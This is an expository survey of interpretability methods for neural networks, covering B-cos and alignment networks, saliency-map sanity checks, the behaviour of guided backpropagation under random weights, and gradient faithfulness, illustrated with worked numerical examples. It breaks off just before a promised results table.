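An ordinary neuron can increase its output by lengthening its weights, but once this unit's weights have length 1, it can increase its output only by turning them towards the input.

$B$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the unit's rank, and $A$ builds the weights from them. When $b = 0$, the weights must therefore lie in a subspace of at most $r$ dimensions. Without this limit, alignment would be trivial, because $AB$ could be the identity. With $b = 0$, the weights would then point exactly along every input, even though the unit had learnt nothing.

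Within a given subspace, the best weights point along $Px$, the projection of the input onto it. If $g$ sets their length to exactly 1, the output is then $\|Px\|$. Training the unit to produce large outputs therefore looks for the subspace that maximises the first of these sums, while PCA without centring maximises the second:

$$\text{alignment unit: } \sum_i \|Px_i\| \qquad\qquad \text{PCA: } \sum_i \|Px_i\|^2$$

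Uncentred PCA squares the projections of the inputs, which gives large inputs more influence. Suppose the data contain the input (3, 0) once and the input (0, 1) four times. PCA picks (1, 0), because the squared projections sum to 9 in that direction and 4 along (0, 1). A rank-one alignment unit settles on (0.6, 0.8), closer to the more frequent input. On the heartbeat data, however, the unit ends up almost exactly along the first principal component, as Oja's rule does.

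To demonstrate this, Böhle and colleagues took three images of handwritten digits and made 3,072 noisy copies. They trained a rank-three unit, without labels, to maximise its average output on the copies. After training, the eigenvectors of $AB$ showed the three original digits without the noise. PCA would find the same three-dimensional space, but its components must be at right angles. Since the images of the digits overlap, the components would be mixtures of the digits.

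### From frequent patterns to discriminative ones

A classifier needs one such unit per class. Böhle and colleagues train these units with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Training raises the output of the correct class's unit and lowers the outputs of the others. If a pattern is equally common in all classes, training pushes each unit's weights both toward it and away from it, so the weights align with patterns that are both frequent and useful for telling the classes apart.

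An experiment with noisy digits illustrates this. The weights resembled the digit in each image but not the background noise, which had nothing to do with the label. The classifier mistook one 3, which had an unusually long top stroke, for a 5. The unit for 3 gave the extra length negative weight, so the weights also showed what counted against the correct answer.

Binary cross-entropy applies the logistic loss to each class, so once the network is confident, the weights almost stop turning towards the inputs. Dividing all outputs by a constant $T$ prevents this, because the weights must then align more closely with the inputs to reach the same confidence. Raising $T$ from 10 to 1,000 improved the explanations of a network trained on CIFAR-10 but lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 93.2%.

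These networks are slow to train because every unit calculates a new weight vector at every position in the image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Optimising for Interpretability*, developed a faster version that limits an upper bound on the weights' length, so the network never has to compute the weights explicitly. They also placed alignment layers on top of ordinary networks. In these combined networks, the aligned weights explain the output in terms of an intermediate layer's activations instead of pixels.

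### The B-cos transform

In 2022, Böhle and colleagues returned to fixed weight vectors and changed how a neuron uses them. If $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, their B-cos transform is

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos\theta) = |\cos\theta|^{B-1}\;\hat w\cdot x,$$

where sgn gives the sign of the cosine. The number $B$ is chosen before training and has no connection with the matrix $B$ above. At $B = 1$, the neuron is an ordinary linear one with weights of length 1. A larger $B$ shrinks its output more when the weights and input are poorly aligned.

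The input (3, 4) has length 5, and its cosine with the weights (1, 0) is 0.6. At $B = 1$ the output is 5 × 0.6 = 3, and at $B = 2$ it is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. The perfectly aligned weights (0.6, 0.8) would give 5 in both cases.

Böhle and colleagues show the effect on training with two small classification problems that have the same cluster of red points but differ in where the other class lies. At $B = 1$, the best weights for the red class define a decision boundary, so they differ considerably between the two problems. For large $B$, they point at the red cluster in both problems, so they act as a template for the red class rather than describing how the two classes differ.

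Two heartbeat examples, (3, 2) with label +1 and (2, 3) with label −1, show the same shift. The table gives the weights of length 1 that minimise the logistic loss on this pair. (For $B$ above 1, a mirror-image solution that points away from (2, 3) does equally well.)

| $B$ | Best weights for class +1 | Cosine with (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0.93, −0.37) | 0.57 |
| 4 | (1.00, −0.07) | 0.79 |
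| 20 | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.98 |

As $B$ grows, the unit stops subtracting the second sensor and starts to match the example, including the heartbeat. With one unit per class, comparing their outputs still classifies both examples correctly.

Template matching gets harder when the disturbance is stronger. The examples (30, 29) and (29, 30) have a cosine of 0.999, so a template for one fits the other almost as well. The weights (1, −1), scaled to unit length, would still separate them, but a unit with these weights would output only 0.01 for the first example at $B = 2$, while a linear unit with the same weights would output 0.71.

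Kindermans and colleagues found that distractors turn weights away from the signal. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) reply that B-cos training aligns the weights with the signal from the start, so nobody has to estimate a pattern afterwards. In their illustration, however, the distractors are separate points in other directions. The heartbeat is a harder case because it adds to the signal within the same input.

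### One matrix for the whole network

A B-cos layer multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix whose rows are the unit-length weight vectors, each scaled by its own factor $|\cos\theta|^{B-1}$. If we call this scaled matrix $\tilde W(a)$, the output of a network with $L$ layers is

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x.$$

The matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input, as in a ReLU network without biases. Networks with this property, including those built from alignment units, are called dynamic linear networks. Multiplying each pixel value by its entry in the row of $W(x)$ for "horse" gives a contribution map, and the contributions add up exactly to the horse score. For $B > 1$, the scaling factors make the layer nonlinear, so it doesn't need a ReLU.

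Black pixels have the value 0, so they could not contribute to this sum. The researchers therefore give each pixel six values: its red, green and blue brightness, and 1 minus each of these. This encoding also lets them turn the weights back into colours and display a row of $W(x)$ as a picture. They leave out pixels whose contribution is not positive, so the pictures omit evidence against the class.

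The equation $f(x) = W(x)x$ holds only if the neurons have no biases. In the 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues tested small networks with biases. With some common normalisation layers, the biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest class scores, and the contribution maps would have left out the biases' share. The researchers therefore removed the biases from their convolutional networks.

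Some networks then learnt a substitute, drawing large positive contributions to every class from the edges of the image and using the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps showed this faithfully, but they looked implausible and people found them hard to read. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets so that the scores of wrong classes only had to be near zero, and the networks went back to using the object as positive evidence. Subtracting the average map over all classes would have hidden the problem without changing the model.

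### Accuracy and localisation in image networks

On CIFAR-10, Böhle and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 93.8% for $B = 1.25$ and fell to 92.4% for $B = 2.5$. An ordinary ResNet-56 gets about 93%. The extra calculations made training and inference up to 60% slower.

To test the explanations, the researchers arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 × 3 grid and computed a contribution map for each class. The localisation score is the share of positive contributions that fall on the correct photograph, and a random map scores 11%. For transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them, the researchers used 2 × 2 grids, where a random map scores 25%. The table compares B-cos maps with integrated gradients, a common method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies that average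 by the difference between the two images.

| Network | B-cos accuracy on ImageNet | Change from ordinary version (points) | B-cos maps | Integrated gradients, same network | Integrated gradients, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90% | 58% | 27% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92% | 51% | 23% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 70% | 32% | 23% |
| Small vision transformer (ViT-Ti) | 60.0% | −10.3 | 70% | 58% | 40% |
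| Large vision transformer (ViT-L) | 75.1% | −0.7 | 74% | 56% | 42% |

All these figures come from the 2023 paper by Böhle and colleagues, who attribute the large loss for ConvNeXt to a training recipe that other researchers had tuned for the ordinary version. Part of the loss in the other convolutional networks comes from the missing biases. When Böhle and colleagues also trained the ordinary versions without biases, the B-cos networks were between 0.6 points worse and 6.2 points better.

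The earlier networks of alignment units were about as accurate as standard networks on small images but less accurate on larger ones. Böhle and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for the best of four ResNet-50 networks trained the same way. They didn't try the full dataset because training took too long.

The researchers also tested those networks by deleting up to a quarter of an image's pixels, starting with the ones the map scored lowest. If the map is right, the class score should hold steady or rise, and the networks' own maps did well on this test. Methods that cover parts of the image and record the change did about equally well in one comparison, but those methods measure the effect of deletion directly. When the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, confidence fell fastest with the networks' own maps. The maps also changed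 when they reset layers to random weights, a basic test of whether an explanation depends on the model.

### Converted language models and graph networks

Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of compute. In 2024, Shreyash Arya and colleagues showed how to convert an existing image network by removing its biases, replacing its linear layers with B-cos layers that start from the same weights, and training it a little further. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to BERT and two similar language models, which were trained to classify text.

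At $B = 1.5$, the converted BERT lost about one percentage point of accuracy on news topics, two on hate speech and four on film reviews. On film reviews, first training the converted model on Wikipedia text for 20 epochs reduced the drop in accuracy to 2.3 points.

Wang and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the words that an explanation ranks highest. The B-cos explanations scored 64, 75 and 60 points on the three datasets, while the best method applied to ordinary BERT scored 52, 58 and 45. Wang and colleagues also joined two texts of different classes, as in the image grids, and measured how much of the positive contribution fell on the correct text. B-cos explanations did better on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews, a method based on Shapley values did slightly better on ordinary BERT (71.3% versus 70.3%).

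Their tests on hate speech with some components removed or changed help to separate the effect of alignment from other changes:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Positive contribution on the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| $W(x)x$, ordinary BERT | 44.9 | 70.2% |
| $W(x)x$, B-cos BERT with $B = 1$ | 57.2 | 70.2% |
| $W(x)x$, B-cos BERT with $B = 1.5$ | 59.7 | 77.6% |
| Gradient times input, B-cos BERT with $B = 1.5$ | 44.9 | 53.6% |

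Most of the gain in comprehensiveness was already there at $B = 1$, when the transform adds no pressure towards alignment, so that part of the gain must come from the other changes, such as removing the biases and using a different loss. The pressure towards alignment accounts for the gain in the last column.

Larger values of $B$ made the explanations concentrate on fewer words. The scaling factor for a cosine of 0.5 is about 2 times that for a cosine of 0.1 at $B = 1.5$, and about 11 times at $B = 2.5$. Comprehensiveness peaked at around $B = 1.5$. Wang and colleagues suggest that above this value, so many words had scores near zero that their ranking meant little.

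Graph networks classify structures such as molecules by having each node repeatedly collect information from its neighbours. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) showed that the output still equals one matrix times the input if nodes add up their neighbours' information and B-cos layers perform the remaining computation. An explanation then gives the exact contribution of every feature of every node. They report small losses in accuracy and explanations that agree more closely with known correct ones than those from three other methods.

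One of their datasets supports this claim especially well. Each molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms, and the nine classes combine the type of halogen with the positions of the two atoms. Either feature alone sorts the molecules into only three groups, so an accurate model has to use both. In another dataset, of handwritten digits, the known explanation is every region with ink. Empty regions, such as the hole in a zero, can also be evidence, so a faithful explanation that includes them could score lower. Groß and colleagues also say that they could not reproduce one competing method's published accuracy on all datasets, so their comparison may understate how well that method performs.

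### What an exact summary leaves out

The unit with weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) shows the limits of the linear summary. At $B = 2$, the scaling factor is 0.6, so $W(x)$ is (0.6, 0). The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0, for an output of 1.8. But if we set the second input to 0, the output rises to 3. The second input affects the output because it turns $x$ away from the weights, which lowers the scaling factor.

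The gradient, about (0.98, −0.29), includes this effect. Multiplying it by the input gives contributions of 2.95 and −1.15, which also add up to 1.8. This happens because doubling the input of a B-cos unit doubles its output, and for any smooth function with this property, gradient times input adds up exactly to the output.

For any function $f$ with a single output, we can write down an exact summary with perfect alignment. The weights $f(x)\,x/\|x\|^2$ always point along the input or directly away from it, and their dot product with $x$ is always $f(x)$. But we learn nothing from them about how $f$ works, so exactness and alignment are not enough to make a summary a good explanation. $W(x)$ is a better candidate because it consists of the weights and scaling factors that the network applied. It shows what the network did with the input once the scaling factors were set, but not how the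 input determined those factors.

The matrix of a ReLU network is more informative about the effect of small input changes, because it stays the same until a neuron switches on or off, so it also gives the gradient. The matrix of a B-cos network changes with almost any change to the input except rescaling.

Transformers have a similar gap. An attention layer replaces each word's activations with weighted averages over all the words, and the linear summary treats the averaging weights as fixed. A word that affected the output only by changing these weights would get no credit, although deleting it could change the answer.

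The deletion tests measure how well the summary predicts the effect of larger changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with hate speech, $W(x)x$ was much better than gradient times input at identifying the words whose removal mattered. So the summary can be useful in practice for altered inputs, even though its exactness doesn't guarantee this.

Deletion tests have their own weakness. In *Optimising for Interpretability*, Böhle and colleagues point out that methods based on altered inputs assume that the model behaves sensibly on images unlike those it was trained on. The same objection applies to the test of their earlier networks, because that test set all six values of a deleted pixel to 0. No real colour produces six zeros, since each brightness is paired with 1 minus that brightness, and the two add up to 1.

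### Does localisation measure faithfulness?

The grid test measures faithfulness only in part, because it assumes that the evidence for "horse" is in the photograph of the horse. If a network raised its horse score because of grass in a neighbouring photograph, a faithful map would show this and score lower. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found that the score rose when they counted only the pixels with the largest contributions, so most of the misplaced contributions were small.

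The test also can't detect errors within a photograph. In a B-cos DenseNet-121, Böhle and colleagues found several neurons that responded preferentially to watermarks. If a watermark determined the network's horse score, a map that highlighted the horse instead would still get 100% on the test. A program that recognised the nine photographs and coloured in the right one would also get 100%, without examining the network.

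The grid is a problem for transformers because attention connects all its photographs from the first layer on. Böhle and colleagues therefore apply transformers to overlapping windows of the grid. This keeps the inputs closer to ordinary photographs but makes the scores harder to compare with those of convolutional networks.

Comparisons of explanation methods on the same network are the most informative, since a B-cos network may use more localised evidence than an ordinary one. B-cos maps score 26 to 49 points higher than integrated gradients on the standard convolutional networks in the 2023 paper. This is good evidence that B-cos maps find the relevant region more reliably, but not that they identify the right feature within it.

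### Frequent patterns and rare evidence

One reason to expect alignment to favour common patterns over rare but decisive ones is that an alignment network has bounded outputs. In an ordinary classifier, well-classified examples lose their influence as the outputs grow. But if the scaled output can't exceed 1, even a perfectly aligned example keeps at least 27% of the largest influence it could have, so common examples continue to shape the weights after the network has learnt to classify them. Misclassified examples still have more influence each, so the network won't necessarily ignore rare evidence.

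The closest evidence comes from the hate speech data, where about 60% of the examples are toxic. At $B = 2.5$, Wang and colleagues found that the model classified many more texts as toxic and had lower accuracy averaged over the two classes. It also assigned more credit to two meaningless marker symbols that appear in every text. The bias towards the more common class did not appear on the balanced datasets.

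They found a similar effect for texts containing the word "black". About 49% of these were toxic, but ordinary BERT classified 53% as toxic and the B-cos model with $B = 2.5$ classified 74% as toxic. The B-cos figure was 60% at $B = 1$ and 57% at $B = 1.5$, so conversion may have strengthened the association even without pressure towards alignment. Judging from the percentages, there were probably only about 100 such texts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

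Wang and colleagues attribute the bias at $B = 2.5$ to a loss of capacity, since a model that must align closely with its inputs can represent fewer distinctions. A loss of capacity could produce the same results without any special preference for frequent patterns. A dataset in which a rare word reverses the label would be a better test, because researchers could vary the word's frequency without changing its effect on the label. Wang and colleagues also argue that the clearer explanations make such biases easier to find, but they did not test whether people could use the explanations to correct the model.

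## Does an explanation that looks like the input reflect the decision?

An explanation that looks like the input does not necessarily reflect the decision. Some attribution methods produce maps that look like the image even when the network's weights are random, because adding up the weights of the active neurons roughly reconstructs the input. Ordinary gradients depend on the weights, but they usually look like noise and can highlight places where the evidence appears in other images. Training a network to withstand small changes to its inputs makes its gradients easier to recognise, but also changes how the network decides.

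### Randomising the weights

If an attribution map shows what a network has learnt, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputed the maps at each stage. For Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 stages. They also randomised each layer separately while the others kept their trained weights, with similar results.

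| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's outputs, weighted by their average gradients, and keeps positive values | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply each pixel by its gradient or by an average of gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs change |
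| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back | The map barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps | The map barely changes |

Adebayo and colleagues also looked at a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. For one X-ray, the network's guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a copy with completely random weights.

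Methods that multiply by the input are misleading in a different way, because pixels with a value of zero stay at zero whatever the gradient is. A handwritten digit on a black background therefore remains visible even if the gradients are noise. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights, the ranking of pixels in the maps stayed similar if they ignored the signs, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

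In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, the control that Chowers and Weiss used for first-layer filters. The gradients changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. They compare such methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet its output looks much like some attribution maps. A bird's outline is a plausible explanation for the label "bird" whether or not the network used it, because the evidence for that label is usually somewhere on the bird.

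A method can pass these tests and still be wrong, because a map may change with the weights without showing what they do. Researchers also disagree about what failure means. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld showed that a method's result on these tests depends on the data. They combined two objects, such as a digit and a shape, in one image and trained separate networks to recognise each. Gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. In an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label may also have the strongest edges, so a good explanation can be hard to tell from an edge map.

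*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient calculation unmodified produce different explanations when the weights are randomized. Researchers still use this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image network, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails.

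### How a random network reproduces its input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain why modified rules fail. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, let $w_i$ be a neuron's weight vector and $v_i$ its output weight. The ordinary gradient and the guided backpropagation map are then

$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i\,w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i\ \text{active},\; v_i>0} v_i\,w_i.$$

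They illustrate their proof with two inputs and eight neurons. For example, suppose the eight weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, starting at 0°, 45° and 90°. The input also has length 1 and points at 22.5°. The ReLU switches off the four neurons whose dot products with the input are negative. The weight vectors of the four active neurons point at −45°, 0°, 45° and 90°, two on each side of the input. Their components perpendicular to the input cancel and their components along it add up, so their sum points exactly along the input.

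The output weights determine how these neurons affect each class score. Suppose that for class A the outer two active neurons have output weights of +1 and the inner two have −1, with the signs reversed for class B. The network then gives class A a score of −1.08 and class B +1.08. The ordinary gradient points directly away from the input for class A and directly along it for class B.

Guided backpropagation discards the negative terms, so it adds the outer pair for class A and the inner pair for class B. Each pair is symmetrical about the input, so both maps point exactly along the input and differ only in length. A viewer would see the same picture for the predicted class as for the other class.

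The effect doesn't require this example's perfect symmetry. Zheng and colleagues proved that if random weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, the filtered sum approaches a multiple of the input as the number of neurons grows. This alignment requires no training. In the ordinary gradient, the random signs of the output weights cancel most of the forward parts as well, leaving noise.

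Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had proved a similar result for guided backpropagation in a convolutional network with normally distributed weights. A convolutional filter only has to reconstruct a small patch, so a moderate number of filters is enough. For filters with 27 weights, they estimated that at most about a thousand are needed to bring the reconstruction error below 0.1. In a trained VGG-16 network, the guided backpropagation map for a photograph of a tabby cat hardly changed when they computed it for randomly chosen classes.

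Zheng and colleagues extended the analysis to a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that passes relevance back only through positive weights, and to two related methods. In each method, discarding terms increases the dot product between the backward signal and the activations of the layer it reaches. They call this a negative filtering rule.

In a deep network, the alignment builds up from layer to layer. Once the backward signal resembles a layer's activations, it emphasizes the neurons that responded most strongly. Their weight vectors tend to point closest to the layer's input, so the next backward step aligns better. The proof assumes that a layer's weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions.

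Their measurements on VGG-16 support this account. The cosine between the map and the image rose as they replaced the ordinary rule with a filtering rule in more layers, and it rose further in a random network than in a trained one. Random weights spread evenly around a ring worked about as well as normally distributed ones, while weights drawn uniformly from a square, which favours the diagonal directions, worked much worse. The effect therefore depended on all directions being equally likely, rather than on the normal distribution that Nie and colleagues had assumed.

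### Other explanations for unchanged maps

Leon Sixt and colleagues gave a different explanation for LRP in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). The rule that keeps only positive weights multiplies the backward signal by one matrix without negative entries after another. Such products turn different starting vectors towards the same direction. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Multiplying both by

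$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives (2, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.95. A second multiplication raises it to 0.999. After enough layers, the map hardly depends on the class or the top layers' weights.

This explanation doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose matrices contain negative weights. Zheng and colleagues also argue that if it were complete, no change to the top layers could affect the maps. When they set most of the weights in those layers to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. Removing so many weights is drastic, but it shows that the maps can depend on the top layers.

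In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues suggested that the test itself was partly responsible for the maps staying the same. According to Zheng and colleagues, Binder's group argued that randomising the top layers preserves the scale of the activations, so the largest ones keep contributing strongly to the map. Zheng and colleagues therefore computed maps from only the largest 10% or only the smallest 10% of a layer's non-zero activations. The two maps differed when they started from a low layer but not when they started from higher layers, so large activations alone can't explain why the maps stay the same.

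### What input-like maps still show

Maps from trained networks reproduce less of the image than those from random networks. In one example, a trained network's maps kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches around it. Zheng and colleagues infer that the background doesn't activate neurons in the higher layers. In their view, such maps show what information the network used from the input, and we shouldn't read them as scores for how much each pixel mattered.

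In one test, guided backpropagation maps were fed back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 as if they were images. For some images, the last layer's contributions to the chosen class were close to those for the original image, while for others they changed considerably. The network classified the originals more accurately in the first group. This is evidence that the maps preserve something useful to the network, but images with a clear outline may simply be easier to classify, both as photographs and as maps.

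"Used" is also too strong a word for what the maps contain. In the eight-neuron example, the same map accompanies scores of +1.08 and −1.08, so it can't show whether the information counted for or against a class. A later layer could also give no weight to an active neuron. The maps are better evidence of which parts of the image reached the active neurons than of how those neurons affected the decision. The contribution maps of B-cos networks can also look like the input, but they come from the matrix the network applied, including its negative terms.

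### Gradients that highlight evidence from other images

An ordinary gradient avoids these problems because it is the exact slope of the output. People often make a further assumption, that the pixels with the largest slopes matter most for the decision. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a method called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients.
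2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked pixels, and another that keeps the same number of bottom-ranked pixels.
3. Train a new network on each copy, and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average. The result was positive for a fully connected network trained on house numbers, but about zero on clothing images for most fractions of pixels. It was negative for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative in those cases.

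Retraining shows what a new network can learn from the selected pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The new network could also learn from the shape of the selection, which depends on the original network's gradients. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has a top and a bottom half. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image. The digit is equally likely to be in either half.

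Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern. When Shah and colleagues always placed the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They call the effect feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

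They proved that this can happen in a simpler dataset. In its smallest version, an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large on all of the first five numbers and zero on the last five. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way.

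A linear classifier that adds up the first five inputs has the same gradient for each of them. If the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the score is 1, and raising the second input would increase the score just as much as raising the first. The gradient correctly measures the effect of changing either input, but only the first input contributed to the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input correctly attributes the whole score to the first input. This is less reliable on BlockMNIST, because the meaningless pattern contains nonzero values.

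Leakage resembles the feature averaging that Li and colleagues found, and it makes a classifier fragile in the same way. Lowering each of the first five inputs by slightly more than 0.2 reduces the score from 1 to below zero.

### Training against small changes

Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks. At each step, it alters each training example's inputs within a set limit to make the network's error as large as possible, then updates the weights on the altered examples. With a limit of 0.35 per input, the classifier that adds up five inputs would fail, so training has to produce a different classifier. For example, a network could ignore any input between −0.35 and 0.35. Its gradient would then be zero on the four inputs that are zero and non-zero only on the one that carries the label.

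When Shah and colleagues trained networks against changes of 0.35, the gradients singled out that input. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. These networks also had positive DiffROAR results on all four real datasets, and stronger adversarial training increased the difference. In these experiments, more sensible-looking gradients accompanied a real change in what the output depends on.

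Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues first noticed that adversarially robust networks have gradients in which people can recognise objects. Other researchers named these perceptually aligned gradients and also found them in networks trained with random noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains them by distinguishing two kinds of change to an image. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and we can picture this part as a curved surface, called the data manifold. A change along the surface, such as a slightly different pose, gives another realistic image, while a change at right angles to it adds something like static.

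Let $P$ project a vector onto the directions along the surface. A tiny random change $u$ alters the output by $\nabla f\cdot u$. Averaging the square over random changes gives a result proportional to $\|\nabla f\|^2$. If we allow only changes at right angles to the surface, it is proportional to $\|\nabla f - P\nabla f\|^2$. Therefore

$$\frac{\text{squared effect of changes off the manifold}}{\text{squared effect of all changes}} = \frac{\|\nabla f - P\nabla f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}.$$

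If a network is much less sensitive to static than to realistic changes, its gradient must lie almost along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues propose that this is why the gradient looks meaningful.

They also explain why training favours this result. Suppose we add $\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2$ to the loss to discourage steep slopes in any direction. If the classes differ along the surface, the network needs some slope there to tell them apart, but it can be flat in the other directions without making more errors on the training images.

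### Three regimes of robustness

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many levels of robustness. They estimated 128 directions along the surface at each image with an autoencoder. They also needed a standard for what a meaningful gradient looks like. For this they used the score from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The score is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They found three regimes:

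- With weak robustness, networks were accurate but sensitive to static, and their gradients looked like noise.
- With moderate robustness, sensitivity to static fell below sensitivity to realistic changes, and accuracy remained high. The gradients resembled the score most closely here.
- With excessive robustness, sensitivity to realistic changes fell too. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients resembled the score less.

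Srinivas and colleagues call the middle regime Bayes-aligned, after the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the best possible use of the data. They claim this classifier's gradient contains only signal and no distractor. In their proof, they write the gradient as a difference between terms for different classes, so anything that affects all classes equally cancels.

The heartbeat dataset is an exception. The second sensor is a suppressor, so it counts as a distractor under their definition, yet the best classifier gives it a weight of −1. The terms don't cancel, because the second reading is informative once we know the first. The claim therefore holds only if the distractor is independent of the signal pixels within each class. A background unrelated to the object might satisfy this, but lighting that falls on both would not.

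These data also show that an explanation can reflect the decision without looking like the input. All the inputs lie on two parallel lines in the direction (1, 1), one for each class. The best weights are perpendicular to both lines, so a gradient can lie completely off the data manifold and still describe the best classifier exactly.

### Does a meaningful gradient describe the network better?

For a linear classifier, the gradient penalty is the same as weight decay, so we can calculate how it changes the best weights in the heartbeat dataset. The table uses the squared loss and again assumes a normally distributed disturbance. It gives only the direction of the weights because the penalty also shrinks the weight vector.

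| Penalty $\lambda$ | Direction of the weights | Cosine with the signal pattern | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0.71 | 100% |
| 1 | (1, −0.80) | 0.78 | 99.4% |
| 10 | (1, −0.29) | 0.96 | 76% |
| 100 | (1, −0.04) | 1.00 | 70% |

As the penalty increases, the weights turn towards the signal pattern, (1, 0), which a scientist would hope to see. But this happens because the classifier cancels less of the heartbeat, and its accuracy falls. The gradient in every row completely describes that row's classifier, so the explanation has not become more faithful, and the last row's weights would poorly explain the first row's decisions. Similarly, a recognisable gradient from a robust image network can't replace the noisy gradient of the ordinary network that someone has deployed.

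Comparing gradients with a diffusion model can't establish faithfulness either, because the diffusion model contains no information about the classifier. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model without class labels and compared its score with the sum of the classifier's gradients for all ten classes. A close match shows that this sum looks like a direction found in real images, but not that the gradient for "horse" marks the evidence for a horse. They report similar results with class-specific gradients and a diffusion model that uses labels.

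Another of their experiments comes closer to testing what the network uses. They placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit as a distractor, then added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. As with BlockMNIST, the result is informative because the researchers knew which part of the image contained the evidence.

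### Smoother maps and the explanation gap

Researchers can also make a map easier to read by smoothing it. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. The result is the gradient of a blurred version of the network, which may behave differently from the original. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the original gradient and the smoothed one the explanation gap.

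Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency. A Fourier transform splits the map into waves, and the expected frequency is the average of their frequencies, weighted by power. Grainy maps therefore have high expected frequencies. Many methods never explicitly construct their blurred network, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency.

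They also tried smoothing the network before training. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which contributes to sharp changes in the gradient. They replaced the ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$, which bends gradually and approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The table shows results for small convolutional networks trained on ten classes of ImageNet. All values are multiplied by 10,000.

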